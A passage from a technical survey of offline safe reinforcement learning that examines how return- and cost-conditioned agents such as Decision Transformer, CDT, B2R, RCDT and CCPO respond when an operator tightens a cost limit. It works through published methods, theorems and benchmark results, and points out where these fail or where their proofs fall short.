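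The first failure is easier to detect and work around. An operator who lowers the budget in steps during testing will see the cost stop falling at 20 and can treat 20 as the lowest usable setting. Testing at budgets inside the data doesn't reveal the second failure, because the agent may follow all of those requests accurately. DT-Concat followed requests accurately until they became unfamiliar.

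The remedy of Nguyen and colleagues could be adapted to costs by taking the lowest-cost episodes, reducing their cost labels by a random amount, and training the network to predict the same actions. If this worked as well as the original, the agent would treat a budget of 5 like a budget of 20. That would remove the breakdown, and with it the most dangerous kind of reversal, but it would replace the second failure with the first, because the agent would still exceed its limit.

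An agent can also start with a familiar budget and receive an unfamiliar input later in the episode. Suppose the operator sets a budget of 20 and an accident incurs a cost of 25, leaving −5 for the rest of the episode. Since costs are never negative, no recorded episode contains a negative cost-to-go, so training has not determined what the agent does next, even though caution is most needed at this point. A developer could replace negative values with zero, which the network may at least have seen in training.

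### Why luck misleads these agents

The walking robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, which means that repeating the actions that once produced a return, from the same state, will produce almost the same return again. In a random environment, a recorded episode may have reached its return by luck, and return conditioning cannot separate luck from good decisions.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a gambling task that has one decision and three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of these gambles has a 50% chance of paying 1 but averages −2.5. The data come from a policy that chooses each action a third of the time.

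When the operator requests a return of 1, the network imitates the episodes that earned exactly 1. Two thirds of those used the safe action and one third used the gamble and won. The agent copies these proportions, so its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17 .$$

The operator asked for 1 and the safe action always gives 1, but the agent loses money on average. The episodes in which the same gamble lost carry a different label, so they don't affect what the agent does when the request is 1. More data would not change this, because the network has learned the proportions correctly.

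Paster and colleagues prove a general condition. Let $z$ be the requested outcome and $I(\tau)$ the outcome of a recorded episode $\tau$. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the agent reliably achieves $z$ if and only if

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z)=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Knowing an episode's outcome must not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. The gambling task violates this condition because the gamble won in every episode that returned 1.

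Their solution, called ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. A network sorts the episodes into groups. Its training rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help predict how the environment will respond. The groups should then reflect what the agent did and carry no information about luck. A return-conditioned agent then trains on the average return of each group.

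Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a standard Decision Transformer on the gambling task and two games. With the requested return that worked best for it, the standard agent averaged −0.02 on the gambling task, while ESPER averaged the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, in which the computer places new tiles at random, the standard agent won at most about 60 percent of games and ESPER about 80 percent. Training the standard agent on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5 percent of them did not improve it. In Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes neglects the rightmost column, ESPER learned to win or lose on request almost perfectly.

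ESPER needs a good model of how the environment responds, and Paster and colleagues warn that its two competing training goals make it sensitive to its settings. Different training runs can also produce different groups, and therefore different labels.

### A tighter request that raises the cost

The same effect can reverse the order of costs. Suppose an agent has one decision. A safe action always costs 2. A gamble costs 0 or 10 with equal chance, so it averages 5. The data contain both actions equally often, and the network has learned them perfectly. When the operator requests a cost $c$, the agent chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

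$$P_{\text{data}}(a)\,P(C=c\mid a).$$

At a request of 2, only episodes with the safe action match, so the agent chooses it and incurs a cost of 2. At a request of 0, only gambles that happened to cost 0 match, so the agent always gambles and its expected cost rises to 5. It would gamble even if only one recorded episode in a thousand contained the gamble, because the safe action never costs 0.

This reversal needs no extrapolation, since both requests occur in the data, and the network makes no errors. No policy here can meet an average limit of 0, so an exact solver would choose the safe action, which has the lowest average cost.

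The example also works when the budget can be met. Suppose the agent has a third action, stopping, which always costs 0, and the data contain it in 10 percent of episodes and each of the other two actions in 45 percent. Then 10 percent of all recorded episodes cost 0 because the agent stopped, and 22.5 percent because it gambled and won. At a request of 0, the agent therefore gambles 69 percent of the time, with an expected cost of about 3.5. This is more than it incurred at a request of 2, even though always stopping would meet the budget exactly.

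The problem might come from treating the budget as a target to match. A developer could instead treat it as a ceiling and have the network imitate every episode whose cost did not exceed the requested budget. The results for the original two actions are as follows.

| Request | Expected cost if the request is a target | Expected cost if the request is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
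| 0 | 5 | 5 |

With a ceiling of 2, two thirds of the matching episodes are safe and one third are lucky gambles, which gives an expected cost of 3. Tightening the ceiling from 10 to 2 now lowers the expected cost slightly, but tightening it from 2 to 0 raises the expected cost to 5. As the ceiling falls, a larger share of the episodes the agent learns from stayed within it only by luck.

ESPER's averages would label the gamble 5 and the safe action 2, so the agent would no longer mistake the gamble for a way to incur no cost. But a request of 0 would then lie below every label in the data, so the agent's response to it would depend on how the network extrapolates. The agent might well choose the safe action, since 2 is the nearest label, but training on the averages does not guarantee it.

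### When no single episode shows the way

Even in a deterministic problem, data that cover every situation may not be enough. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for agents that, like RvS, see only the current state and the requested return. For any such method, the paper constructs a deterministic problem where the data contain every action in every state, but the agent still misses the best possible return by at least half a point when asked for it. The reward for a single step is at most one point. The training labels record the sum of future rewards and can lose the information about which step earned what.

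In a driving example, one recorded trip costs 0 in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, and another costs 10 in the morning and 0 in the afternoon. If both cars pass through the same place at noon, the first trip's morning and the second trip's afternoon can be combined into a trip that costs 0. But both recorded trips are labeled 10 at the start, so a request for 0 there matches neither. Combining parts of episodes, which researchers call stitching, may therefore meet a tighter budget than any in the data, but the agent has no example of how to do it. Zhou and colleagues address this by learning a model of the environment, using it to simulate new trips that contain such combinations, and adding those trips to the training data.

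In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the running request at each step with the highest return found in the data from the current state, which keeps the requests inside the data. In the driving example, the cost version's request at noon would be 0, whatever cost the morning had incurred. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that standard return conditioning can reach with requests from the data.

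This rule has two drawbacks for a budget-conditioned policy. The operator no longer controls the request, so there is no limit to tighten. Also, in a random environment, the best recorded outcome may be due to luck. When choosing between the safe action and the gamble, the rule would set the requested cost to 0 and select the gamble.

### Making agents follow the request

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tried to bring the achieved return closer to the requested one in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*. They trained a Decision Transformer on data from a simulated four-legged robot and found that most of its attention went to state tokens and very little to return tokens. The return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line during each episode and ended far below zero for every request, so the agent kept earning reward at the same rate after it had reached its target. This agrees with the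 account of Nguyen and colleagues, and it shows that an agent that can ignore its request may do so even when the requested return is within its training data.

Their redesigned agent, RADT, processes returns separately from states and actions. One component attends only to return tokens. Another uses each step's return token to rescale that step's state and action tokens. On the four-legged robot's medium-replay data, the average gap between requested and achieved return fell from 23.2 to 3.5, on a scale where requests run from 0 to 100. The gap fell from 8.1 to 4.0 on walker2d, but only from 36.9 to 36.3 on the HalfCheetah medium data.

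These tests used only requests inside the data, which Tanaka and colleagues spaced evenly at seven points between the bottom 5 percent and the top 5 percent of recorded returns. RADT forces the network to use the request, as DT-Concat did, so it may also break down when asked for returns outside the data.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. Yang and Zhang retrained several agents and requested returns in steps of 100. For each robot, they used the same range of requests across all three datasets. The HalfCheetah range went up to 12,135, which is expert level. The medium and medium-replay data come from agents that perform about a third as well as an expert, so many of these requests were probably outside the data, but they are not reported separately.

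| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, requests inside the data (Tanaka and colleagues) | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Root-mean-square error, requests up to expert level (Yang and Zhang) | 30.9 | 50.2 |

The two rows use different scales and training runs, so we can compare only how each row ranks the methods, and that ranking reverses between the rows. An agent that scored zero at every request from 0 to 100 would have a root-mean-square error of about 58. RADT's 50.2 is close enough to that to suggest a collapse over much of the range.

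Decision Transformer's errors look more like those of an agent that ignores the requested return. On the HalfCheetah medium data its error was 29.2, close to the error of about 30 that an agent would have if it scored 43 whatever the request. Yang and Zhang report almost no response to the request on this robot. That conflicts with the near-perfect match between requested and achieved returns that Chen and colleagues found on HalfCheetah, and the wider range of requests explains only part of the difference.

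Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, adds what the other training methods lack: a term that compares one request with another. It uses a critic, a second network that estimates the future return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. During training, the method shifts the request by a random amount $\delta$ and compares the new action $\hat a^{\delta}$ with the original action $\hat a$. If the higher of the two requests leads to the action with the lower estimated return, the method adds a penalty of

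$$\big|Q(s,\hat a^{\delta})-Q(s,\hat a)\big| .$$

If the order is already correct, the penalty is zero. The shifts are large, with a standard deviation of 10,000 or more on the robot tasks, so training covers many requests far outside the data.

The root-mean-square error averaged 9.0 over nine datasets, compared with 21.4 for Decision Transformer and 18.6 for RADT. Part of the gain comes from a change to the network, but the penalty alone reduced the error to 12.8. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, the error was 17.8, compared with 50.2 for RADT. This suggests that comparing requests during training can prevent a collapse that forcing attention does not prevent.

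The penalty encourages the right order but does not guarantee it. It applies only to the pairs of requests that training samples, and it relies on the critic. When Yang and Zhang stopped updating the critic after its initial training, the average error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the added error was at low requests, where the robot often fell within the first few steps. On a maze task with rare rewards, the critic's estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the returns that followed, compared with 0.94 on one of the walking robots. Serious accidents are also rare, so a critic that estimates cost may have the same problem.

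A cost version would penalise the agent whenever a tighter budget led to an action with a higher estimated future cost. But the critic in Q-Align DT doesn't take the request as an input, so it scores both actions as if the agent would behave the same way afterwards. In the earlier example, the car should turn onto a quiet road when its budget falls from 3 to 1. If the critic's estimates are based on a car that would otherwise wait behind the lorries, the main road has an estimated cost of 0 and the turn a cost of 1, so the penalty would discourage the turn. A critic that took the budget as an input could account for the change in later behaviour, but it would have to be accurate at budgets for which the data contain no episodes.

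## Constrained Decision Transformer: a cost limit given as an input token

Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues, adds a cost target to a return-conditioned agent. The input at each step includes a return-to-go and a cost-to-go, which are the reward and cost still to come in the episode. The operator sets both targets at the start, for example a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward it earned and the cost it incurred from these targets. The network predicts the next action from the last ten steps.

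As in Decision Transformer, the network learns to reproduce recorded actions from labels that describe the rest of the episode. In the training data, an episode labelled with a cost-to-go of 10 cost exactly 10, although Liu and colleagues describe this number as the "maximum allowed" cost.

CDT also picks its actions partly at random. The network outputs a bell curve over actions, and training minimizes

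$$-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)-\lambda\,H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)],$$

where $o$ is the input sequence, $a$ the recorded action and $H$ the entropy, a measure of how spread out the curve is. The second term discourages the network from becoming too sure of one action. If a deterministic agent mistakes a dangerous action for the best one, it takes that action every time, while a random one takes it only some of the time.

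### Relabelling requests that no episode matches

The requested reward and the cost limit can conflict. For example, recorded episodes may often reach a reward of 80 at a cost of 40 but never at a cost of 20. An operator can create this conflict by tightening the cost limit without lowering the requested reward. Liu and colleagues tested such conflicts by fixing the cost limit and raising the requested reward. When they trained CDT without their remedy, its cost kept rising with the requested reward and eventually exceeded the limit.

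Their remedy adds relabelled copies of good episodes to the training data. The procedure draws a random cost $\kappa$ between the lowest and highest recorded costs, and a random reward $\rho$ above the best reward recorded at that cost. It then finds the episode $\tau^*$ with the highest reward among those that cost at most $\kappa$. Finally, it copies that episode and raises all its labels by fixed amounts, so that they start at $\rho$ and $\kappa$:

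$$g'_t=g_t+\rho-R(\tau^*),\qquad h'_t=h_t+\kappa-C(\tau^*).$$

Here $g_t$ is the return-to-go and $h_t$ is the cost-to-go. For example, suppose a dataset has three episodes, with rewards of 40, 60 and 90 and costs of 5, 12 and 30. No episode matches a request for a reward of 80 at a cost of 20. The highest-reward episode with a cost of at most 20 has a reward of 60 and a cost of 12, so its reward labels rise by 20 and its cost labels by 8. If the episode has four steps, the labels change as follows.

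| Step | Reward earned | Cost incurred | Return-to-go, old → new | Cost-to-go, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 60 → 80 | 12 → 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 45 → 65 | 12 → 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 30 → 50 | 8 → 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 15 → 35 | 0 → 8 |

The actions stay the same. When the requested reward can't be reached within the cost limit, the network learns to produce behaviour with a reward of 60 and a cost of 12, giving up reward to stay within the limit.

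The episode $\tau^*$ chosen for relabelling also never costs more under a tighter limit. Every episode that fits a tight limit fits a looser one, so the exchange argument for exact solutions applies to the choice of $\tau^*$. In the example, the chosen episode costs 30 at a limit of 30, 12 at a limit of 20 and 5 at a limit of 10. In a deterministic task, an agent that imitated the relabelled copies perfectly would keep this order, provided the operator always requested a reward above any in the data. CDT does not guarantee this, because it trains one network on both the copies and the original episodes, and the published implementation weakens the order slightly by choosing at random among episodes close to the best one.

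The procedure creates no copies for limits below the lowest recorded cost. Liu and colleagues likewise define their problem as adapting to any limit between the lowest and highest costs in the data.

Choosing the best low-cost episode also favours lucky ones. Liu and colleagues assume that a policy can reliably reproduce every recorded episode, but they tested what happens when it can't. In a simulated drone task with a cost limit of 10, they altered the labels of up to 2 percent of the high-cost episodes to make them look safe, then tried two defences. Choosing at random among neighbouring episodes kept the cost between 3.1 and 8.6. Deleting episodes with rare combinations of reward and cost worked until 2 percent of the labels were false, when the cost reached 13.2. This second defence could also remove the few safe episodes that tight limits depend on.

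### Results at a single limit

Liu and colleagues removed parts of CDT one at a time and tested each version on five simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10. The table shows cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Version | Average reward | Average cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
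| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 |
| Full CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

With only a cost token, the policy's average cost was about 44 against a limit of 10. The average was about 15 for the version without relabelling and about 7 for the full CDT. The full CDT stayed within the limit on all five tasks, while the other two versions exceeded it on all five.

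The figure for deterministic actions exaggerates the benefit of randomness because it comes mostly from one task, Car-Run, where the cost was 17.5 times the limit. On the other four tasks, the cost averaged 1.30 times the limit. The evidence for relabelling is more consistent, because removing it pushed the cost over the limit on every task.

These results concern compliance at one limit. They provide no evidence about whether CDT grows more cautious when the limit falls.

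### Changing the requested cost

To test that, Liu and colleagues fixed the requested reward, varied the requested cost and plotted the resulting cost. They compared CDT with multi-task behaviour cloning, a simpler agent that predicts the recorded action from the current state and the episode's total cost. Each plotted point averages 20 episodes from each of three training runs.

Both agents adapted to requested costs within the range of the data. When the requested cost exceeded the highest recorded cost, the simpler agent's actual cost rose sharply on Car-Run and its reward fell on the other tasks, while CDT's cost levelled off. This resembles the difference between RvS, which broke down outside its data, and Decision Transformer, which did not respond to unfamiliar requests. The same explanation may apply, since the simpler agent joins the limit to the state in a single input.

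The plots mark the highest recorded cost on each task but not the lowest, and the paper does not discuss limits below the lowest cost. Some tasks may have hardly any such limits to test. On Car-Run and Drone-Run, for example, agents that imitated only safe episodes incurred almost no cost, which suggests that the data include episodes with costs near zero.

Liu and colleagues report that CDT's cost correlates strongly with the requested limit and stays below it. Neither finding rules out a tighter limit leading to a higher cost, and Liu and colleagues do not test for this. They also list the lack of a rigorous safety guarantee among CDT's limitations.

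### A ceiling trained as a target

In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that CDT wrongly trains the cost limit as a target, like the requested reward, when it should be a ceiling. When the operator sets a limit of 20, the network imitates episodes with a total cost of about 20. The data may contain few such episodes, and an agent that imitates them stays so close to the limit that a small error violates it.

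In one illustration, a simplified driving task rewards speed but penalises any speed above 10. An agent trained only on episodes at a speed of 10 repeatedly exceeded 10 and then corrected itself, while one trained on all the safe speeds settled below 10.

The objection applies only partly to CDT, because relabelling already attaches lower-cost episodes to looser limits. But relabelling does this only for requests that no recorded episode matches, and it copies only the best episodes. When a recorded episode matches the request, the cost label is still a target.

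Boundary-to-Region (B2R) treats the limit as a ceiling throughout. It first deletes every episode that cost more than the limit $d$. It then shifts the cost labels of the remaining ones so that they all start at $d$:

$$h'_t=h_t+d-C(\tau).$$

With a limit of 20 and episodes that cost 5, 12, 20 and 35, B2R deletes the last episode and raises the cost labels of the others by 15, 8 and 0. CDT's relabelling uses the same calculation, but B2R applies it to every safe episode and leaves the reward labels unchanged.

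A looser filter keeps every episode that a tighter one keeps, so the training sets are nested. Lowering the limit removes the highest-cost episodes first, so the average cost of the rest cannot rise. In the example, the average is 18 at a limit of 40, 12.3 at 20 and 8.5 at 12. The same holds among episodes with equal reward. In a deterministic task, an agent that imitated each set perfectly would therefore be monotone, provided the requested reward stayed the same. In a random task, luck could still lead to a higher cost under a tighter limit.

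Su and colleagues also offer a probabilistic guarantee that B2R stays within its limit $d$, but their proof does not establish the stated probability. They assume that the agent's predicted cost is below $d$ by at least $\delta/2$ and that its prediction errors are small. In the case they treat as safe, however, the proof bounds the actual cost only by $d+\delta/2$, which is above the limit.

### Within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks

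Su and colleagues tested B2R on DSRL, the standard public benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning. Its 38 tasks come from three simulators. In SafetyGym, robots navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym has shorter running and circling tasks, and MetaDrive simulates driving in traffic. They tested agents at cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym and 10, 20 and 40 in the others, and counted an agent as safe on a task if its average ratio of cost to limit was below 1.

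By this measure, B2R was safe on 35 of the 38 tasks and CDT on 21. B2R failed on three circling tasks, with average ratios of 2.14, 1.90 and 1.36. Su and colleagues explain that high rewards come with high costs in these datasets, which therefore contain too few examples of the precise control the tasks require.

The 35 safe tasks include the driving task easysparse, where B2R's cost ratio averaged 0.70. But a separate table in the same paper shows that the model trained for a limit of 20 violated that limit on this task, with a ratio of 1.08.

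A simpler way to treat the limit as a ceiling would be to set CDT's target below the real limit, leaving a safety margin. Su and colleagues tried targets of 100, 90, 80 and 70 percent of the limit on four tasks. On the circling task CarCircle, the average ratio of cost to the real limit fell steadily from 0.90 to 0.61. On a driving task with medium traffic, CDT hardly responded to the tighter targets, with ratios of 1.92, 1.86, 1.97 and 1.85. The rise between the 90 and 80 percent targets is small enough to be chance, but a margin of 30 percent still left the cost at almost twice the limit.

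### One model for several limits

For the main B2R results, Su and colleagues train a separate model for each cost limit, because filtering and shifting both depend on the limit $d$. These results therefore do not come from a budget-conditioned policy. In the training data for a limit of 20, every episode starts with a cost-to-go of 20. If an operator started that model at 10 instead, it would receive a combination of starting state and cost label that never occurred in training.

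The paper also tests a version that serves several limits. It filters and shifts the data separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, then trains one model on all three sets. An episode that cost 5 therefore appears three times, with starting labels of 10, 20 and 40. The paper reports costs as multiples of each limit, so multiplying by the limit gives the actual costs, which are comparable across limits.

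| Task | Models | Cost at limit 10 | Cost at limit 20 | Cost at limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easysparse (driving) | one for all limits | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| easysparse (driving) | one per limit | 2.6 | 21.6 | 32.4 |
| BallCircle | one for all limits | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| BallCircle | one per limit | 8.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| AntVelocity | one for all limits | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| AntVelocity | one per limit | 4.5 | 9.2 | 13.6 |

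The shared model's cost fell with each tighter limit on all three tasks, although it exceeded the limit of 20 on the driving task. On BallCircle, its costs at limits of 20 and 40 were almost equal, so their order could be due to chance.

With separate models, tightening the BallCircle limit from 40 to 20 raised the cost from 6.4 to 15.8, although both models stayed within their limits. The model for the looser limit also earned less reward, 0.65 against 0.70. An exact solver would have switched to the other model's behaviour, which was allowed at a limit of 40. Training did not preserve the correct order of the training sets.

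Each figure averages 60 episodes, and the table has no error margins. Results for the same limit can differ a lot within the paper. In another comparison, a B2R model for AntVelocity at a limit of 10 incurred a cost of 9.9 instead of 4.5, more than the 9.2 at a limit of 20. Three tasks are too few to conclude that sharing a model prevents reversals. Su and colleagues tested the shared model only at limits it was trained for, so its behaviour at 5 or 30 is unknown.

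The paper's averages by simulator include another possible reversal. On the driving tasks, average cost rises between the limits of 10 and 20, then drops at 40. If these costs are multiples of the limit, as elsewhere in the paper, the actual cost fell only if the multiple fell by more than half, because the limit doubled from 20 to 40. On easysparse, for example, the separate models' ratios of cost to limit are 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81, but the actual costs rise throughout.

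Tight limits leave fewer episodes after filtering. To measure the effect of scarce data, Su and colleagues trained B2R for a limit of 10 on random samples of the safe episodes. The cost on BallCircle was 8.8 with 20 percent of the episodes and 25 with 5 percent. The higher cost exceeds that of every BallCircle model in the table at a limit of 20 or 40. A shortage of safe episodes could therefore lead to a higher cost at a tight limit than at a looser one, even if the method worked well at looser limits.

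### The coverage theorem

Bai and colleagues analyse how the amount of matching data affects an agent like CDT. They assume unlimited data and a perfectly trained network, so the only remaining errors come from the method itself. Let $F(s)$ be the pair of reward and cost that the operator requests from state $s$, and let $\beta$ be the policy that produced the data. The trained agent then chooses action $a$ with probability

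$$\pi_F(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(F(s)\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(F(s)\mid s)} .$$

The agent takes each action as often as it occurs in the data, adjusted for how much that action raises or lowers the chance of getting exactly the requested reward and cost. Under the same rule without the reward request, an agent asked for a cost of 0 preferred a gamble to a safe action.

Let $F_R$ and $F_C$ be the requested reward and cost at the start, and $J_R$ and $J_C$ the averages that the agent achieves. The theorem states that, on average over starting states,

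$$F_R-J_R\le K\varepsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha+2\Big)H^2,\qquad F_C-J_C\le K\varepsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha+2\Big)H^2 .$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $K$ is a constant. The randomness $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance that a step departs from a fixed rule that determines the reward, the cost and the next state. The theorem assumes that, from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the data-collecting policy's episodes have exactly the requested reward and cost. This share is called coverage. The theorem also assumes that the requested reward and cost fall after each step by the amounts the fixed rule gives.

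The factor $H^2$ arises because an episode has $H$ chances to depart from the rule, and one departure can change the total by an amount proportional to $H$. The term $1/\alpha$ accounts for luck in the training data. Flukes may be a tiny share of all episodes, but the agent learns only from episodes that match the request, and if few match, flukes can make up a large part of them. The 2 covers departures while the trained agent is acting.

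For example, if an episode has 100 steps that each cost at most 1, the chance of departure is 1 in 100,000 per step, and $K=1$, then the bound is 1.2 when a tenth of episodes match the request and 10.2 when one in a hundred does. When only one in a thousand matches, the bound is about 100, the most the whole episode could cost, so it no longer rules anything out.

When no episodes match both the requested reward and the requested cost, $\alpha$ is zero and the theorem does not apply. The fraction in the formula for $\pi_F$ becomes zero divided by zero, so the data do not determine what the agent does. This always happens for a limit below the lowest recorded cost. It can also happen well inside the recorded range, since many episodes may have a cost of 20 and many a reward of 80 without any having both. CDT's relabelled copies do not restore coverage in the theorem's sense, because their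 labels differ from the rewards and costs that the episodes produced.

Even when the bound has become useless, an agent may extrapolate well with no matching data, but the theorem provides no reason to expect it.

### Does the theorem limit overshoot?

As printed, the second inequality limits only how far the cost falls below the requested limit. Safety requires a bound on $J_C-F_C$, the amount by which the cost exceeds that limit. An agent that always incurred the highest possible cost would satisfy the printed inequality.

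The proof contains what is needed to fix this. Bai and colleagues work through only the reward half and state that the cost half proceeds "analogously". In the reward half, they separate action sequences that would produce the requested total under the fixed rule from those that would not. The first kind contribute no gap. For the second kind, they bound the absolute size of the gap, and they do the same for random departures. Repeating these steps for cost gives

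$$|F_C-J_C|\le K\varepsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha+2\Big)H^2 ,$$

which limits overshoot as well.

The two-sided version also yields a condition for monotonicity, which Bai and colleagues do not discuss. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the bounds at two limits $d_1<d_2$. The cost at the tighter limit is at most $d_1+B_1$, and the cost at the looser one is at least $d_2-B_2$. The order is therefore guaranteed whenever

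$$d_2-d_1\ge B_1+B_2 .$$

The inequality as printed is useful here because it keeps the cost at the looser limit from falling too low. With bounds of 10.2 at a limit of 20 and 1.2 at a limit of 40, the sum is 11.4, which is less than the gap of 20 between the limits, so the order is guaranteed. If the looser limit were 30 with the same bound, the gap would be only 10 and a reversal would be possible. In a fully deterministic task, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the agent matches every covered request exactly and no reversal can occur between covered limits.

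All of this assumes an agent with unlimited data and no training error. Real agents have limited data and imperfect training, and the theorem does not quantify the resulting errors.

### RCDT and the benchmark average

Bai and colleagues use the theorem to motivate RCDT, short for Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer. It adds three things to CDT. Training gives more weight to episodes with high reward and low cost, it favours actions with a high estimated future reward, and it penalises actions with a high estimated future cost. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, adjusts itself by

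$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-\kappa)\},$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the estimated cost of the current policy and $\eta$ a step size. The penalty grows when the estimate is above the reference level $\kappa$ and shrinks when it is below.

The reference level was 10 in every experiment, although the operator might later request a cost limit of 20 or 80. The cost critic takes the state and the action as inputs, but not the requested limit. The penalty therefore encourages lower costs regardless of the limit requested. None of the three additions compares the agent's behaviour at one limit with its behaviour at another.

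Like CDT, RCDT uses a single model for all the cost limits on a task. Averaged over 17 SafetyGym tasks, RCDT's cost was 0.95 times the limit and its reward was 0.59, compared with 1.09 and 0.55 for CDT. The cost ratio was 0.68 for RCDT and 0.77 for CDT on BulletSafetyGym, and 0.71 and 0.95 on MetaDrive. RCDT still had ratios above 1 on four of the SafetyGym tasks, reaching 2.46 on one, while CDT had ratios above 1 on eight.

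Comparisons this close depend on how researchers train the baseline. On the task PointPush2, Su and colleagues report a cost ratio of 0.65 for CDT and Bai and colleagues report 1.69, so CDT counts as safe in the first paper and unsafe in the second.

Bai and colleagues also tested RCDT on poorer data by removing the highest-reward episodes. When they removed the top 40 percent on the HalfCheetah task, CDT's cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit, and RCDT's rose from 0.08 to 0.75 times the limit. Removing the lowest-cost episodes would have tested tight limits more directly.

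Bai and colleagues report only averages over the three limits, so their results do not show whether RCDT incurs lower costs at tighter limits. RCDT scored 0.95. An agent that incurs costs of 19, 38 and 76 at limits of 20, 40 and 80 would get the same score, and so would one that incurs costs of 36, 30 and 24, even though the second agent becomes more dangerous each time the operator tightens the limit.

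## Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization: three trained limits, thirteen tested

An agent that imitates recorded episodes needs data containing episodes like the one the operator requests. Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns to estimate the future reward and cost of each action at any limit. It trains online, running agents at a few limits, and uses the estimates to calculate how the agent should act at limits where no agent has collected data.

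### Separating the action from the limit

CCPO has two critics, one for future reward and one for future cost. Each one multiplies a part that depends only on the state and action by a part that depends only on the limit $d$:

$$Q_r(s,a,d)=\psi_r(s,a)\cdot z_r(d),\qquad Q_c(s,a,d)=\psi_c(s,a)\cdot z_c(d).$$

Here $\psi$ and $z$ are lists of $M$ numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose $M=2$ and $z_c(d)=(1,\,d/2)$. If driving fast has $\psi_c=(10,\,1)$, its estimated future cost is $10+d/2$, which is 20 at a limit of 20 and 30 at a limit of 40. To estimate the cost at a limit of 30, the critic combines the $\psi_c$ it has already learned for driving fast with the new value $z_c(30)=(1,\,15)$, which gives 25.

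In this example, the estimated cost falls as the limit $d$ falls because the entries of $\psi_c$ are positive and those of $z_c$ never decrease as $d$ grows. CCPO caps the size of the entries of $\psi_c$ but enforces neither condition.

### Turning a limit into a price

The second stage calculates a new distribution over actions for each limit. It looks for the distribution with the highest estimated reward, subject to two constraints: the average estimated cost must stay within $d$, and the distribution must stay close to the current policy. The solution is

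$$q_d(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s,d)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a,d)-\lambda_d\,Q_c(s,a,d)}{\eta_d}\Big).$$

The number $\lambda_d$ is the price of a unit of cost, and a larger $\eta_d$ keeps the new distribution closer to the old one. CCPO finds both by minimizing a convex function, which has no false minima for the search to get stuck in:

$$g(\lambda,\eta)=\lambda d+\eta\kappa+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\exp\Big(\frac{Q_r-\lambda Q_c}{\eta}\Big)\Big].$$

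Here $\kappa$ is the largest permitted distance from the old policy. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the "$+\,\eta$" before the last term.)

The limit affects the policy by changing the penalty on each unit of cost. Suppose driving fast has an estimated reward of 10 and cost of 40, and driving slowly has an estimated reward of 6 and cost of 10. The old policy chooses each half the time, and $\eta$ stays at 4.

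| Limit | Price $\lambda$ | Chance of driving fast | Average estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 73% | 31.9 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 67% | 30 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 33% | 20 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 17% | 15 |
| 10 | no finite price | 0% | 10 |

At a limit of 40, the constraint has no effect, so $\lambda$, the dual variable that penalizes cost, is zero. As the limit tightens, $\lambda$ rises and the car drives fast less often. At 10, no finite $\lambda$ is large enough to enforce the limit. FSRL, a public code library, caps the dual variable in its version of the single-limit method that CCPO extends. Once a dual variable reaches its cap, tightening the limit further no longer raises it.

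The costs in the table are in the right order because every row uses the same critics and the same old policy. Any distribution allowed at a limit of 20 is then also allowed at 30, so the exchange argument for exact solutions applies to the estimated costs. In CCPO, however, the critics and the old policy change with the limit. A distribution close to the old policy at 20 may be too far from the old policy at 30, and the critics may score it differently there. The exchange argument then fails, even though CCPO solves the optimization problem exactly at each limit.

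### One network imitates every limit

CCPO then trains a single network $\pi_\theta$ to imitate all the calculated distributions. It maximizes the average, over limits and states, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q_d}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,d)\big],$$

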